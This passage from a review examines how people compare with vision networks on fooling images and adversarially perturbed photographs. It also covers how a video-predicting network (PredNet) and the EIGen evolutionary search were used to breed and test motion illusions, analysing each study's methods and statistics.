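The orange curve that the network classified as a volcano can show how much agreement comes from eliminating labels alone. Suppose a viewer rules out every label that doesn't go with an orange curve and guesses among the rest. "Volcano" always survives. If each of the other labels survives with probability p, the chance of matching the network when there are n labels is

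(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

With four labels and p = 1/2, the formula gives a 46.9% chance that the viewer matches the network. If all three alternatives also fit an orange curve, p is 1 and the chance drops to 25%. These predicted rates are close to the 49.8% and 28.5% that Dujmović and colleagues found for ten pictures with random and look-alike alternatives, respectively. With two labels and p = 1/2, the formula gives 75%, and participants in Zhou and Firestone's first experiment scored 74.2%.

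This kind of guessing explains less of the result with 48 labels. With p = 1/2, the formula gives only 4.2%, but participants matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, possibly because they recognised a few outright. If they named three of the 48 correctly nine times out of ten and guessed as before on the others, the average would be about 9.5%.

The data fit this explanation fairly well. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures and very high for a few, including the one labelled "chain-link fence", which looks like a chain-link fence. For at least three-quarters of the pictures, the label people chose most often wasn't the network's. From the same data, Zhou and Firestone had stressed the more favourable finding that the network's label was among people's top five choices for 63% of the pictures.

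The choice of pictures can matter even more than the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five pictures for each class. For ten of these classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which picture looked most like the class, such as a penguin, and which looked least like it. They then showed the best picture from each class to one new group and the worst to another, with four labels to choose from. Agreement with the network was well above the chance level of 25% for the best pictures and significantly below it for the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. Experimenters who used only the best pictures would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who used only the worst.

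Three more experiments varied the pictures in other ways.

- With ten labels, people matched the network on about 26% of pictures evolved for an ImageNet classifier. For directly encoded pictures evolved for a digit classifier, agreement was no better than chance.
- The researchers made new static-like images by following the gradient of one ImageNet classifier at a time. They showed people three of these images and asked which contained a given object. Agreement was at chance overall, and it wasn't significantly above chance for any single image.
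- They chose 20 evolved pictures that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. Agreement was above chance with random alternatives and below chance with look-alike ones.

The last of these results matters most for a search that uses several networks as its proxy. With the look-alike labels, two networks chosen at random agreed on a picture's label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the networks.

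However, these labels were biased against the network. The researchers asked 20 people what each picture looked like and used their answers to choose the alternatives. They also excluded pictures that looked like their class. People will usually prefer labels suggested by other people to a network's label, so a score below chance is weak evidence about how similar people and networks are in general. It does show that even when ten networks agreed on a label, it wasn't the one people found most natural.

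### What the remaining agreement means

Even so, people match the networks more often than they would by guessing. Zhou and Firestone suggest that this is because the pictures share visible features with the things networks mistake them for. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* it. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express this difference because it must always pick the label that fits best, and the experiments forced participants to do the same. Zhou and Firestone don't claim that participants recognised most of the pictures, and they doubt that people could identify them without some idea of the possible labels.

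The elimination model supports this modest claim. It produces agreement only if the network's label fits the colour and shape that people notice, and a network relying entirely on invisible details would not be expected to produce such a label. Dujmović and colleagues also accept that counting participants above chance is a reasonable test of whether any agreement exists, but they object to using it to measure how much there is. The features people noticed in these pictures fit many labels, while the network assigned one of 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence.

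The two sides differ more over what it would mean if people and networks failed to agree. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone asks when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in ability. Zhou and Firestone apply this kind of reasoning to the panda, arguing that a person who can't detect the perturbation may have the same idea of a gibbon as the network but weaker eyes. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone make a related argument about sound: people may know more about a stimulus than they can report, so asking them directly can give a wrong estimate of how much human and machine perception overlap.

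Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of human eyesight can't be the main reason people and networks disagree. The same algorithm produced some pictures with high agreement between people and networks and others with none, and there is no sign that it used finer details in the second group. Networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes in ways anyone can see. This is a good answer for the evolved pictures, but it doesn't settle the question for very small perturbations, where eyesight is an obvious limit. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could see the gibbon in the perturbed panda image, even in a forced choice.

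### Pairs of almost identical photographs

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and left both on the screen until the participant answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions showed the same object, any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations.

The proxy was a group of six networks. The researchers made perturbations at four strengths (ε = 2, 4, 8 or 16). At each step of the search, they randomly rotated, resized and shifted the image so that the result would work on different screens and at different viewing distances. Each participant judged 96 pairs, plus eight catch trials. The table gives the results of three experiments, averaged over all four strengths. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded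 50%.

| The two versions | Participants | Points above 50% | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 | One version may simply be sharper |
| Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
| Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same object perturbed toward "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 | The question makes little sense |

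The classes varied, and cats serve as the example here. Each experiment's design makes up for a flaw in another's. If people were just choosing the sharper or more distorted picture, they would choose the same one whether asked about cats or trucks, but in the third experiment their preference changed with the question. That experiment asked people which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and they may have interpreted this in different ways. The first experiment asked the more natural question of which of two cats looked more like a cat.

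The researchers tested several other explanations. In the experiment with flipped perturbations, the unflipped versions looked more distorted, but a separate test showed that people weren't choosing on that basis. The researchers found no evidence that the most visible perturbations had the most influence. In the cat-and-truck experiment, they found little sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible for the effect.

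The preference was stronger with larger perturbations, but people showed it even when no colour value changed by more than 2 out of 255. At that strength, participants in the third experiment chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Perturbations made with robust networks, which are trained to resist small image changes, later affected people much more.

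This separate network was also poor at predicting *which* pictures would influence people. The rank correlation between its preference and people's was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Human responses to any one picture are noisy, so the true correlations are probably higher. Still, if a search used this network to pick the best of 1,000 perturbations with a correlation of 0.29, the winner's effect on people would be only about 0.9 standard deviations above average, according to the simple selection formula given earlier.

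Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable benefit from imitating the eye's blur. They also compared convolutional networks, which apply small local filters in a way loosely modelled on the visual system, with self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly. Perturbations from both kinds influenced people. When participants had to choose which of the two was closer to the named class, they more often picked the one from the self-attention networks.

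Those perturbations contained more edges, and people were slightly more likely to choose the version whose perturbation had stronger edges. The researchers conclude that people and networks make similar choices because both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, rather than because the networks are built like a brain.

### A biased choice and a changed picture

These results don't show that people saw a cat in the omelette. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. People asked to classify single perturbed photographs made few mistakes, even with ε at 16.

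The model used earlier for brief displays shows how both results can be true. Suppose each version of a photograph gives the viewer a noisy impression of how cat-like it is, with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer picks the higher one. If the average impressions differ by d, the viewer picks the more cat-like version with probability

Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A result of 52% corresponds to a d of 0.07, and 56% corresponds to about 0.21. A difference of 0.2 can therefore produce a measurable preference between two versions of a photograph and still leave a clearly visible dog looking like a dog.

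An effect this small appears only when researchers combine many people's answers. If the 96 pairs were split evenly among the four strengths, each person judged 24 pairs at the weakest one. The standard error of one person's score would then be about 10 percentage points, five times the size of the effect. Averaging over 389 people reduces it to about half a point.

Elsayed and Mozer believe that the perturbation produces a perceptual signal too faint for people to notice but strong enough to influence a choice. This is plausible, and earlier research has found similar effects with other weak signals. But a participant might instead notice a slightly pointed edge, decide that it suits "cat" better than "truck", and choose that version even though the picture looks no more like a cat. The preference would be the same either way. Asking people to reproduce what they saw, as in the Müller-Lyer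 experiments, could help separate the two explanations, but would be difficult with an effect this small. A viewer who sees motion in a still pattern, by contrast, can report it without choosing between two pictures.

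## Breeding motion illusions with a video-predicting network, 2018 to 2021

The best-known still picture that seems to move is Rotating Snakes, which the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka published in 2003. It shows discs of concentric rings, each repeating black, blue, white and yellow in that order. Most people see the discs turn, especially the ones they aren't looking at directly. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, note that the illusion is almost as strong in black, dark grey, white and light grey.

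Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017), in *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, had already measured the effect by cancelling it. Their observers moved their eyes next to a physically rotating disc and adjusted its speed until it looked still. The illusory speed was about 1 degree per second but depended on the disc's two greys. The illusion was pronounced when the dark grey had up to 25% of the brightness of white and the light grey had between 20% and 75%. When both greys were much lighter, around 70% and 95%, the disc seemed to turn weakly the other way.

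Rotating Snakes is one of a family of patterns named after Fraser and Wilcox, who described the effect in 1979. These patterns repeat an asymmetric brightness profile, such as a slow ramp from dark to light followed by a sudden drop. A symmetrical profile would look the same from both sides, so nothing in it would favor motion in one direction. In Fraser and Wilcox's experiment, 75% of participants reported motion. Fish, flies, monkeys, cats and lions also react to these patterns, though nobody knows what they see.

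### What might cause the motion

People see the pattern drift in episodes, when it first appears and again whenever they blink or move their eyes, according to Mather and Cavanagh (2025) in *Pupil dilation underlies the peripheral drift illusion*. Kubota, Hayakawa and Ishikawa (2021), in *Dynamic perceptive compensation for the rotating snakes illusion with eye tracking*, built a display that counteracts the illusion, and the display worked better when it accounted for the viewer's gaze. But people's eyes move in every direction, while each disc seems to turn mainly one way, so something else must convert the eye movements into a consistent rotation.

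One proposal is that visual neurons respond faster to high-contrast parts of the pattern than to low-contrast ones. *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation* explains that the brain could misread this timing difference as a difference in position. Mather and Cavanagh object that the known delays last only tens of milliseconds, while an episode of the illusion lasts about two and a half seconds.

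Bach and Atala-Gérard need only ordinary motion detectors, which compare the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. Suppose the pattern appears on a screen that was a uniform mid-grey (0.5, where black is 0 and white is 1). Each detector's output is then half the difference between one stripe and the next. For stripes of 0, 0.05, 1 and 0.5, the four outputs are

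−0.025, −0.475, 0.25, 0.25

and they add up to zero. Real neurons saturate, however, so doubling a strong input less than doubles the response. If each output is replaced by its square root, keeping the sign, the four become

−0.158, −0.689, 0.5, 0.5

and the total is about 0.15, a net signal for motion in one direction. For greys of 0.25 and 0.75 the outputs cancel with or without saturation, and this combination lies between the two regions where people see opposite rotations. The model's main failure is that it predicts equally strong rotation in both regions.

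Mather and Cavanagh attribute the illusion to the pupil, which briefly narrows after a blink or eye movement and then slowly widens, making the pattern on the retina brighter. In their experiment, the light reaching the eye rose by more than 15% on average as the pupil widened, and episodes of the illusion lasted longer when the pupil took longer to widen. There were only four participants, two of whom were the researchers. Mather and Cavanagh accept that other mechanisms may contribute, and the explanations overlap because the motion detectors could be responding to the change in brightness as if it were motion.

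The evolutionary search is based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its visual input and uses the errors to correct itself. In a moving world, an uneven pattern of light might be a good sign that something is about to move. A viewer of the still image Rotating Snakes would then see the motion that the brain predicts.

### How PredNet predicts a video

Predictive coding inspired PredNet, a network that Lotter, Kreiman and Cox introduced in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (2016). PredNet is a stack of layers, each of which predicts its own input and passes on only the part it got wrong. The network performs four operations for every new frame.

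1. Starting at the top, each layer updates its memory from three things: its previous memory, its previous error, and the new memory of the layer above.
2. Starting at the bottom, each layer uses its memory to predict its input.
3. The layer compares that prediction with the actual input and calculates the error.
4. A set of small filters processes the error, and the result becomes the input to the next layer up.

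If A is the actual input and P is the prediction, the error has two parts:

E = [max(0, A − P), max(0, P − A)]

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.7 and the lowest layer predicted 0.5, the two parts of the error are 0.2 and 0. If the layer had predicted 0.9, they would be 0 and 0.2, and for a perfect prediction both are 0. The upper layers therefore receive only a processed version of the errors made below them, not the video itself.

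On the first frame, the network's memory is empty and it predicts a uniform blank, so nearly the whole picture counts as error. Its second prediction is a blurred copy of the first frame. The network has motion to extend only after that.

Training adjusts the filters to reduce the errors, and needs no labels because the next frame of the video is the right answer. Lotter and colleagues first used computer-generated faces that turned at a steady speed. PredNet's average squared error was 0.0152, about an eighth of the 0.125 from repeating the last frame.

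PredNet follows the theory of predictive coding only in part. Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, trained it on short videos of people handling objects. The theory implies that errors shrink from layer to layer as the network explains more of its input, but in PredNet they grew. Each layer should also reduce its own errors, but PredNet predicted best when training counted only the errors of the lowest layer, as Lotter and colleagues had also found. An illusion in PredNet is therefore weaker evidence about predictive coding in the brain than the network's design suggests.

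Rane and colleagues also found that when an object moves smoothly, PredNet extends the movement. If several things could happen next, it blurs the moving region, which keeps the average error low. If nothing moved in the last two frames, it copies the last frame. When shown the same still picture repeatedly, PredNet should therefore output a slightly blurred copy of it.

### Showing Rotating Snakes to the network

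*Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) reported that PredNet, a video-predicting network, predicted rotation in Rotating Snakes, a still image that people see as rotating. The team trained PredNet on video from cameras that visitors to Disney World in Florida wore on their caps. They used eight videos from five people, about five hours or 530,000 frames, and shrank every frame to 160 × 120 pixels. The videos were not recorded to study illusions. Because the cameras moved with the wearers' heads, the network had few chances to learn that copying the last frame is a good strategy.

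The researchers first tested the network on real motion, using videos of a propeller turning 15 times a minute. After about 40,000 training frames, it predicted rotation in the correct direction for both clockwise and anticlockwise videos. Its predictions were stronger for anticlockwise rotation, but when the researchers mirrored the videos, they became stronger for clockwise rotation. The researchers attributed the difference to a slight asymmetry in the propeller's shape.

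For the illusion, they gave the network the same still picture 20 times, and it predicted a 21st frame. They added that prediction to the sequence as if it were a real frame and had the network predict a 22nd, then a 23rd.

To compare the predictions, they calculated the optical flow with the Lucas-Kanade method, a standard technique from 1981. It takes a small patch of the first image and looks for the shift that best explains how the brightness of each pixel changed in the second. If a patch moves u pixels to the right and v pixels down, then for small shifts

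change in brightness ≈ −(u × horizontal slope + v × vertical slope)

where the slopes describe how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Each pixel supplies one such equation, and the method picks the u and v that fit them best. The researchers then converted the resulting vectors into a speed of rotation around the centre of the ring.

After about 400,000 training frames, ten times as many as it had needed for the propeller, the network's predictions for Rotating Snakes began to rotate in the direction people see. Control pictures with similar shapes and colours, which look still to people, produced only small vectors and no rotation. When one picture contained four rings, the predicted rings turned in different directions at the same time, and each direction matched human reports.

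The last result also differs from what people see. A person would be very unlikely to see all four rings turn at once, because the illusion fades in whichever ring the viewer is attending to. The speed people see also changes from moment to moment. PredNet has no eye movements or blurred peripheral vision, and Watanabe and colleagues describe it as an abstract reproduction of a small part of biological vision. If the human illusion depends on eye movements, the network must produce its rotation in another way or reproduce only one stage of the process.

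The vectors may be partly wrong, because Lucas-Kanade assumes that every change in brightness comes from movement. If a patch gets lighter from left to right by 0.05 per pixel, and the second prediction is 0.005 darker at every point, the method calculates a shift of 0.1 pixels to the right, although the patch may only have become darker. Such errors tend to cancel over a full repeat of the pattern, because the sharp drop in brightness contributes in the opposite direction. Whether they cancelled here depends on how each patch lined up with the rings. In Mather and Cavanagh's account, the same ambiguity fools the human eye when the pupil widens.

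It is also unclear how typical the network was. In their significance tests for the propeller, Watanabe and colleagues treated versions of the network saved between 400,000 and one million training frames as separate measurements, although each version inherited nearly everything from the one before. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) later trained new PredNets from scratch, and these did not consistently reproduce the illusion.

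*Artificial Perception Meets Psychophysics* (2021) extended the comparison with people, though it did not evolve any designs. It combined network models with human experiments on snake-like designs in three and four colours, with a wide range of brightness, and measured how strongly each design seemed to rotate.

### How EIGen breeds a pattern

A network that responds to a known illusion might also serve as a proxy in a search for new ones. Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Evolutionary Generation of Visual Motion Illusions*, built such a search, called EIGen (Evolutionary Illusion GENerator). They used two PredNets, one trained on the colour video from Disney World and one on a black-and-white copy. Each generation goes as follows.

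1. NEAT supplies 50 CPPNs, divided into five species of ten.
2. Each CPPN draws a picture. The program arranges it as concentric rings, with a repeating pattern in each ring and the pattern reversed in the neighbouring ones.
3. The program repeats the picture 20 times and feeds the sequence to PredNet, which extends it by two frames.
4. Lucas-Kanade turns the difference between two images into a set of motion vectors.
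5. The fitness function reduces the vectors to a single score.
6. NEAT ranks the CPPNs by score within each species and breeds the next generation from the best.

Only the CPPNs evolve during a run, while PredNet and the flow calculation stay the same. One generation takes about 1,100 PredNet steps (50 pictures, each with 20 repeats and 2 predictions), which is a small amount of computation.

The stopping score of 0.8 comes from the 2026 version of the paper. In 2021, Sinapayen and Watanabe usually stopped the program when the best picture no longer changed or the score seemed high. In the notes published with the code, they likewise tell users to stop it when they like the result or when it stagnates. Although no person ranks the candidates, someone who stops the program because a picture looks good does a little of the selection.

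### The fitness rule

In 2021, Sinapayen and Watanabe described in words what a good set of vectors should look like. The later version turns that description into a rule. The program discards any vector longer than 0.3 and requires at least 24 to remain. It then adds two terms, one for how well the vectors line up (weighted 0.7) and one for how strong they are (weighted 0.3).

The arithmetic is simplest when all the vectors have the maximum length of 0.3. Let x and y be the horizontal and vertical parts of each vector, measured in units of that length so that both run from −1 to 1. The score is then

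F = 0.7 × (1 − var(x) × var(y)) + 0.3 × mean|x|

where var is the variance, a measure of how much the values differ from one another, and |x| is the size of x regardless of its sign.

Suppose both variances are 0.1 and the average horizontal size is 0.15 before rescaling, which is 0.5 in these units. The alignment term is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99, and so

F = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

This picture would pass the stopping score of 0.8.

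Once a picture has enough vectors, the strength term can change its score more than the alignment term can, despite its smaller weight. A vector's two parts can't both vary much, because together they cannot exceed its length. The product of their variances is therefore at most 0.25, which keeps the alignment term at or above 0.75. After weighting, alignment can change the score by at most 0.175, compared with 0.3 for strength.

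A second oddity concerns the meaning of "horizontal". Take a ring that rotates perfectly, with every vector at full length. Measured against the edges of the picture, its vectors point in every direction equally often. Both variances are 0.5 and the average of |x| is 2/π, or about 0.64. The score is

F = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.72

A perfect rotation would thus never reach 0.8. It would score no better than vectors pointing in random directions, because the rule does not use the vectors' positions. A picture that slid sideways as a whole would get the maximum score of 1.

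But EIGen did find patterns with predicted rotation, so the program probably measures each vector relative to its ring, with x running along the ring and y across it. The paper's references to "tangential" and "normal" vectors also suggest this. In those coordinates, a perfect rotation has no y component and scores 1. A pattern still scores 1 if neighbouring rings turn in opposite directions, because the variance of x, though large, is multiplied by zero. Purely radial motion scores only 0.7, so x and y would have to be swapped to reward expanding or shrinking patterns.

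Reversing every vector changes neither the variances nor the average size, so it does not change the fitness score. In informal polls, people who saw motion in the evolved patterns saw the kind that PredNet predicted, such as rotation, but apparently in the opposite direction. Sinapayen and Watanabe say they have several hypotheses but no conclusive explanation.

The reversal is a problem for the idea that people see their brain's own predictions. If they did, and PredNet made the same predictions, the directions should agree, as they had for Rotating Snakes in 2018. The cause may be mundane, such as swapping the two images in the flow calculation, which would reverse every vector. Until someone finds the cause, the evolved patterns support the claim that PredNet can predict whether people will see motion and what kind, but not its direction.

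### What the researchers added by hand

Sinapayen and Watanabe developed the fitness function from earlier versions whose patterns fooled PredNet but not people. Of the three failures they show, one has only a few vectors, and the other two have many but in no clear direction or position. They responded with four conditions.

| Condition | How the program applies it | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
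| Many vectors | At least 24 must remain | A pattern with few vectors had failed |
| Large vectors, but not huge ones | Strength term, and a maximum length of 0.3 | Huge vectors mostly came from instability in the flow calculation |
| Agreement with some neighbours | Alignment term | Patterns with disordered vectors had failed |
| Opposition to other neighbours | Rings with alternating patterns | People seemed to need it in order to see motion |

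Lucas-Kanade measures shifts in pixels, so the maximum vector length restricts the program to predicted movements of less than a third of a pixel. Sinapayen and Watanabe draw the vectors at 60 times their real length to make them visible. When the signal is this faint, a small error in sharpness or brightness could be measured as motion, and the search can favor pictures that cause such errors.

They admit that they can justify only one of the four conditions, the preference for large vectors. They don't know why more vectors should be better, or why people need both agreement and opposition when PredNet predicts motion without either. The fourth condition, opposition between rings, has a large effect on people but none on the proxy, because it doesn't increase the number or size of the vectors. This means that PredNet is missing something about how people see these patterns.

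Nguyen and colleagues had responded to proxy exploitation by retraining their classifier on the pictures that fooled it. Sinapayen and Watanabe left PredNet unchanged and changed the rules around it. This avoids the work of retraining, and it works if the failures share a visible feature that a rule can exclude. But those rules drew on what people had learned by looking at pictures, so the search could run without human judgement only because the researchers had built theirs in beforehand.

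The layout contributed even more. Alternating rings resemble the structure of Rotating Snakes and make the third and fourth conditions much easier to meet. According to Sinapayen and Watanabe, filling the rings with random colours isn't enough to produce an illusion, so the CPPNs still had to find a suitable pattern of light and dark. The researchers don't know whether the program would have found any illusions without the layout.

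Human knowledge also entered through the choice of network. Sinapayen and Watanabe say that other training videos would work equally well, as long as the trained network detects motion in well-known illusions. This is a sensible check on a proxy for human perception, but it excludes networks that don't respond to known illusions, however well they predict video.

### Two old illusions found again

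EIGen often converged on rings with a smooth gradient from dark to light, which closely match a version of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion that Kitaoka drew in 2011. The search produced these gradients even though PredNet's training video contained no such illusions and the fitness function has no term for brightness gradients.

The second rediscovery came when the researchers allowed only pure black or white pixels. The program then always produced a circular version of Kitaoka's "medaka school", a pattern named after a small Japanese fish. The pattern has no grey, so its uneven profile comes from a gradual change in how much of each stretch is black.

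Sinapayen and Watanabe had not yet formally tested their new patterns, and they offered the rediscoveries as a hopeful sign because others had already established that the originals work. This argument is reasonable for the Fraser-Wilcox pattern but weaker for the medaka pattern. PredNet predicted extremely little motion in the medaka pattern, and one of the two researchers sees no motion in either EIGen's version or Kitaoka's.

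Rediscovering an illusion is also weaker evidence when the search starts close to it. Sinapayen and Watanabe note that their four conditions accurately describe the vast majority of motion illusions designed by people. A program that can draw only alternating rings, and whose score rewards what existing illusions have in common, is fairly likely to produce one of them. The gradients are the part the program had to find itself, and they are the best evidence that PredNet's errors are related to human ones.

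The colour patterns seemed weaker than both the black-and-white ones and colour illusions by human designers. Sinapayen and Watanabe suggest that this may be because human designers rarely use colour gradients, while the CPPNs produced a lot of them. A CPPN calculates colour from smooth functions of position, which makes gradients easier to produce than flat blocks of colour like those in Rotating Snakes. The generator may therefore be partly responsible for the weakness, although the researchers did not test this by using the same proxy with a different generator.

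The patterns don't work on everyone, and their effect depends on viewing conditions. According to an estimate in the notes that accompany the code, about 25% of people will see something in an average motion illusion. The notes recommend a bright room and a wandering gaze, and warn that the direction of motion can reverse in the dark and that some people get used to an illusion until it stops working. An informal poll under such conditions can show that some people see a pattern move, but not how many do or whether a hint about what to expect influenced their answers.

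In *Fooling You, Fooling Me*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Sinapayen recalls being surprised by how strong some of the patterns were. The article also quotes Alexandra Gomez-Villa, who generates colour illusions with other kinds of network. Models can produce new examples of known illusions, but she calls finding a new kind "the tricky part". EIGen's patterns are all new examples of a family of illusions known since 1979.

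### From shared failures to shared mechanisms

Sinapayen and Watanabe wanted more than new illusions. They argue that a system's failures can reveal more about how it works than its successes do. Many different mechanisms will get the right answer, since the right answer is the same for all of them, but there are countless ways to be wrong. Two systems that go wrong in the same unusual way may well have a mechanism in common. Their argument has four steps:

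1. Document a failure in a biological system, in this case that people see motion in still patterns.
2. Reproduce the failure in an artificial system.
3. Find new failures in the artificial system.
4. Check whether the biological system fails in the same way.

The 2018 experiment covered the second step, and EIGen was meant to supply the third. Nautilus reports another example of the second step from Watanabe's institute. Researchers there built a network to predict the next image and found that it reproduces Benham's top, an illusion in which a moving black-and-white pattern appears coloured.

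The fourth step is the strongest part of the argument because researchers can't adjust a model to reproduce an illusion that nobody has seen yet. They can keep adjusting it until it reproduces a known illusion, so a match of that kind shows little. In 2021 researchers had only informal polls for this step, and a survey of 293 people came four years later.

How much a success at this step would prove depends on how likely it was anyway. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the two systems share a mechanism change like this:

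new odds = old odds × P(patterns work if shared) / P(patterns work if not shared)

Suppose the odds that the program shares a mechanism with human vision start even, and that a shared mechanism would give the patterns an 80% chance of working on people. If a program without the mechanism had only a 1% chance of producing working patterns, a success would raise the odds to 80 to 1. If the alternating rings and four hand-made conditions gave such a program a 40% chance, a success would raise the odds only to 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the ring layout and the conditions clearly move the real case from the first example toward the second, because they make success without the mechanism more likely. If patterns bred without the ring layout worked, they would be better evidence of a shared mechanism.

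When PredNet wrongly predicts motion in a picture, the artificial system has failed, whether or not people see motion there. The three discarded patterns therefore belong in the fourth step, where they count against a shared mechanism. Sinapayen and Watanabe acknowledge that the model "does not entirely overlap with human perception". But they revised the fitness function until the search stopped producing such patterns, so those that remain are not a fair sample of PredNet's mistakes. Showing people a random, unfiltered sample of pictures in which PredNet predicts motion would give a better estimate of how often people and PredNet are fooled by the same pictures.

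It is also unclear which mechanism PredNet and human vision might share. The motion detectors in Bach and Atala-Gérard's model make no predictions, yet they respond to the same uneven sequences of brightness, and the model also accounts for the region where the rotation reverses. If people see motion in EIGen's patterns, that would be equally consistent with predictive coding and with saturating motion detectors. PredNet might also have learned something that works like a motion detector, because a network has to detect movement before it can predict how it will continue.

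Repeating the search with an array of motion detectors in place of PredNet, but with the same generator, rings and number of candidates, could separate these explanations. If both searches bred equally good illusions, the success of the first would be little evidence about the role of prediction. A better test would be to search for patterns on which PredNet and the motion detectors give conflicting results, and ask people which ones appear to move.

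## Testing the network and its illusions against people, 2022 to 2026

EIGen's surviving patterns are weak evidence of how PredNet responds to pictures in general. In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) tested the network more broadly, on 1,500 images in five groups of 300. Kitaoka had designed all but one of the motion illusions. As in the 2018 experiment, they showed PredNet each picture repeatedly and measured the optical flow between two of its predictions.

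The table gives the average length of the flow vectors in arbitrary units. Lucas-Kanade measures flow only at distinctive points, while the Farneback method measures it across the whole picture.

| Group | Lucas-Kanade | Farneback |
|---|---|---|
| Motion illusions | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Modern paintings | 0.052 | 0.24 |
| Realistic paintings | 0.036 | 0.092 |
| Photographs of animals, vehicles and other movable things | 0.035 | 0.11 |
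| Photographs of buildings, mountains and other still things | 0.037 | 0.11 |

Both methods separate the illusions from the other groups, but the first column exaggerates the gap. The mean of 0.71 has a standard error of 0.18, so the averages for the 300 individual illusions had a standard deviation of about 3.1 (0.18 × √300), more than four times their mean. Lengths can't be negative, so a few pictures with very long vectors must have pulled the average up. EIGen discards such vectors as unreliable. The Farneback figures vary much less, and by that method the illusions score less than three times as high as modern paintings.

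Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the network accurately distinguished illusions from other images, but group averages don't show how many individual images it would classify correctly. The groups also differ in other ways. For example, most motion illusions repeat one small unit many times, while few photographs do. A sixth group of repeating patterns that look still to people would have been a useful control.

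### Rings made from a building and a column

PredNet also predicted large movements in parts of a few ordinary pictures, where people see none. Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that these parts might contain the building block of an illusion, which people would notice only when it was repeated. They chose a photograph and a painting, which had large vectors on a building and on some columns, respectively. They cut a small strip from each picture where the vectors were largest, placed 20 copies side by side, and bent the row into a ring. This procedure is still a search guided by a learned proxy, though nothing evolves, because they used PredNet's predictions to pick the strips from 1,200 ordinary pictures.

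The researchers used the cancellation method to test whether people saw the rings turn. This involves finding the real rotation that makes the illusory one vanish.

1. The observer looks at a fixed point with one eye. A ring appears for half a second, well off to the left, where motion illusions of this kind are strongest.
2. The ring physically turns at one of 15 speeds, from 2.1 degrees per second clockwise to 2.1 degrees per second anticlockwise. One of the speeds is zero. The observer has to answer "clockwise" or "anticlockwise".
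3. After 30 trials at each speed, the researchers plot the share of anticlockwise answers against the speed and fit an S-shaped curve. The ring looks still at the speed where the answers split evenly.
4. They do the same with a mirror image of the ring.

The mirror image removes any habit of favouring one answer. Count anticlockwise speeds as positive, and let v be the illusory speed and b the observer's bias. The original ring looks still at a physical speed of p₁ = −v − b. Mirroring reverses the illusion but not the bias, so the mirrored ring looks still at p₂ = v − b. Then

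v = (p₂ − p₁)/2

and the bias drops out. Suppose the original looks still when it turns at 0.5 degrees per second clockwise, and the mirror image when it turns at 0.3 anticlockwise. The illusory speed is (0.3 + 0.5)/2, or 0.4 degrees per second.

Each of the five observers completed 900 trials. Two had co-written the study, but the other three didn't know its purpose. All five saw both rings turn. The illusory speed ranged from 0.18 to 0.48 degrees per second for the ring from the photograph and from 0.29 to 0.96 for the ring from the painting. For comparison, Atala-Gérard and Bach had measured about 1 degree per second for Rotating Snakes.

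The observers also agreed that the photograph's ring seemed to turn anticlockwise and the painting's ring clockwise. PredNet's predictions for the original pictures implied anticlockwise rotation for both, so it matched the observers on one ring out of two, which is the average result of guessing. Because the observers all agreed, testing five people instead of one adds nothing to this comparison.

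The researchers then fed the finished rings to PredNet. It predicted large movements but no consistent rotation for the photograph's ring, and only small movements for the painting's ring, although four of the five observers had seen the painting's ring turn faster. Repeating the strip had made people see motion that they didn't see in the single strip, but it had no such effect on the network. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that PredNet is poor at combining information across a picture, which the brain probably does in its higher visual areas.

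They didn't test rings made from strips where the network had predicted no movement. An uneven strip of light and dark, repeated around a circle, already has most of the features of a Fraser-Wilcox pattern, so strips chosen at random from the edges of buildings might have worked just as well.

### Ten networks with the same training

Kobayashi and colleagues relied on one trained network, as Watanabe's team had in 2018. A network starts with random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data can behave differently. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, tested whether the illusion depends on those starting weights. They first confirmed that a network shared by Watanabe's team predicts rotation in Rotating Snakes. They used a newer version of the network because the one the team first released had an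 error in its training data. They then trained ten PredNets on 820,000 frames of the same Disney World video, changing only the random starting weights.

| Picture | What most people see | Shared network | Ten new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Snakes, colour | Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | 4 anticlockwise, 1 clockwise, 5 weak or no rotation |
| Rotating Snakes, greyscale | Anticlockwise | No rotation | No rotation in any |
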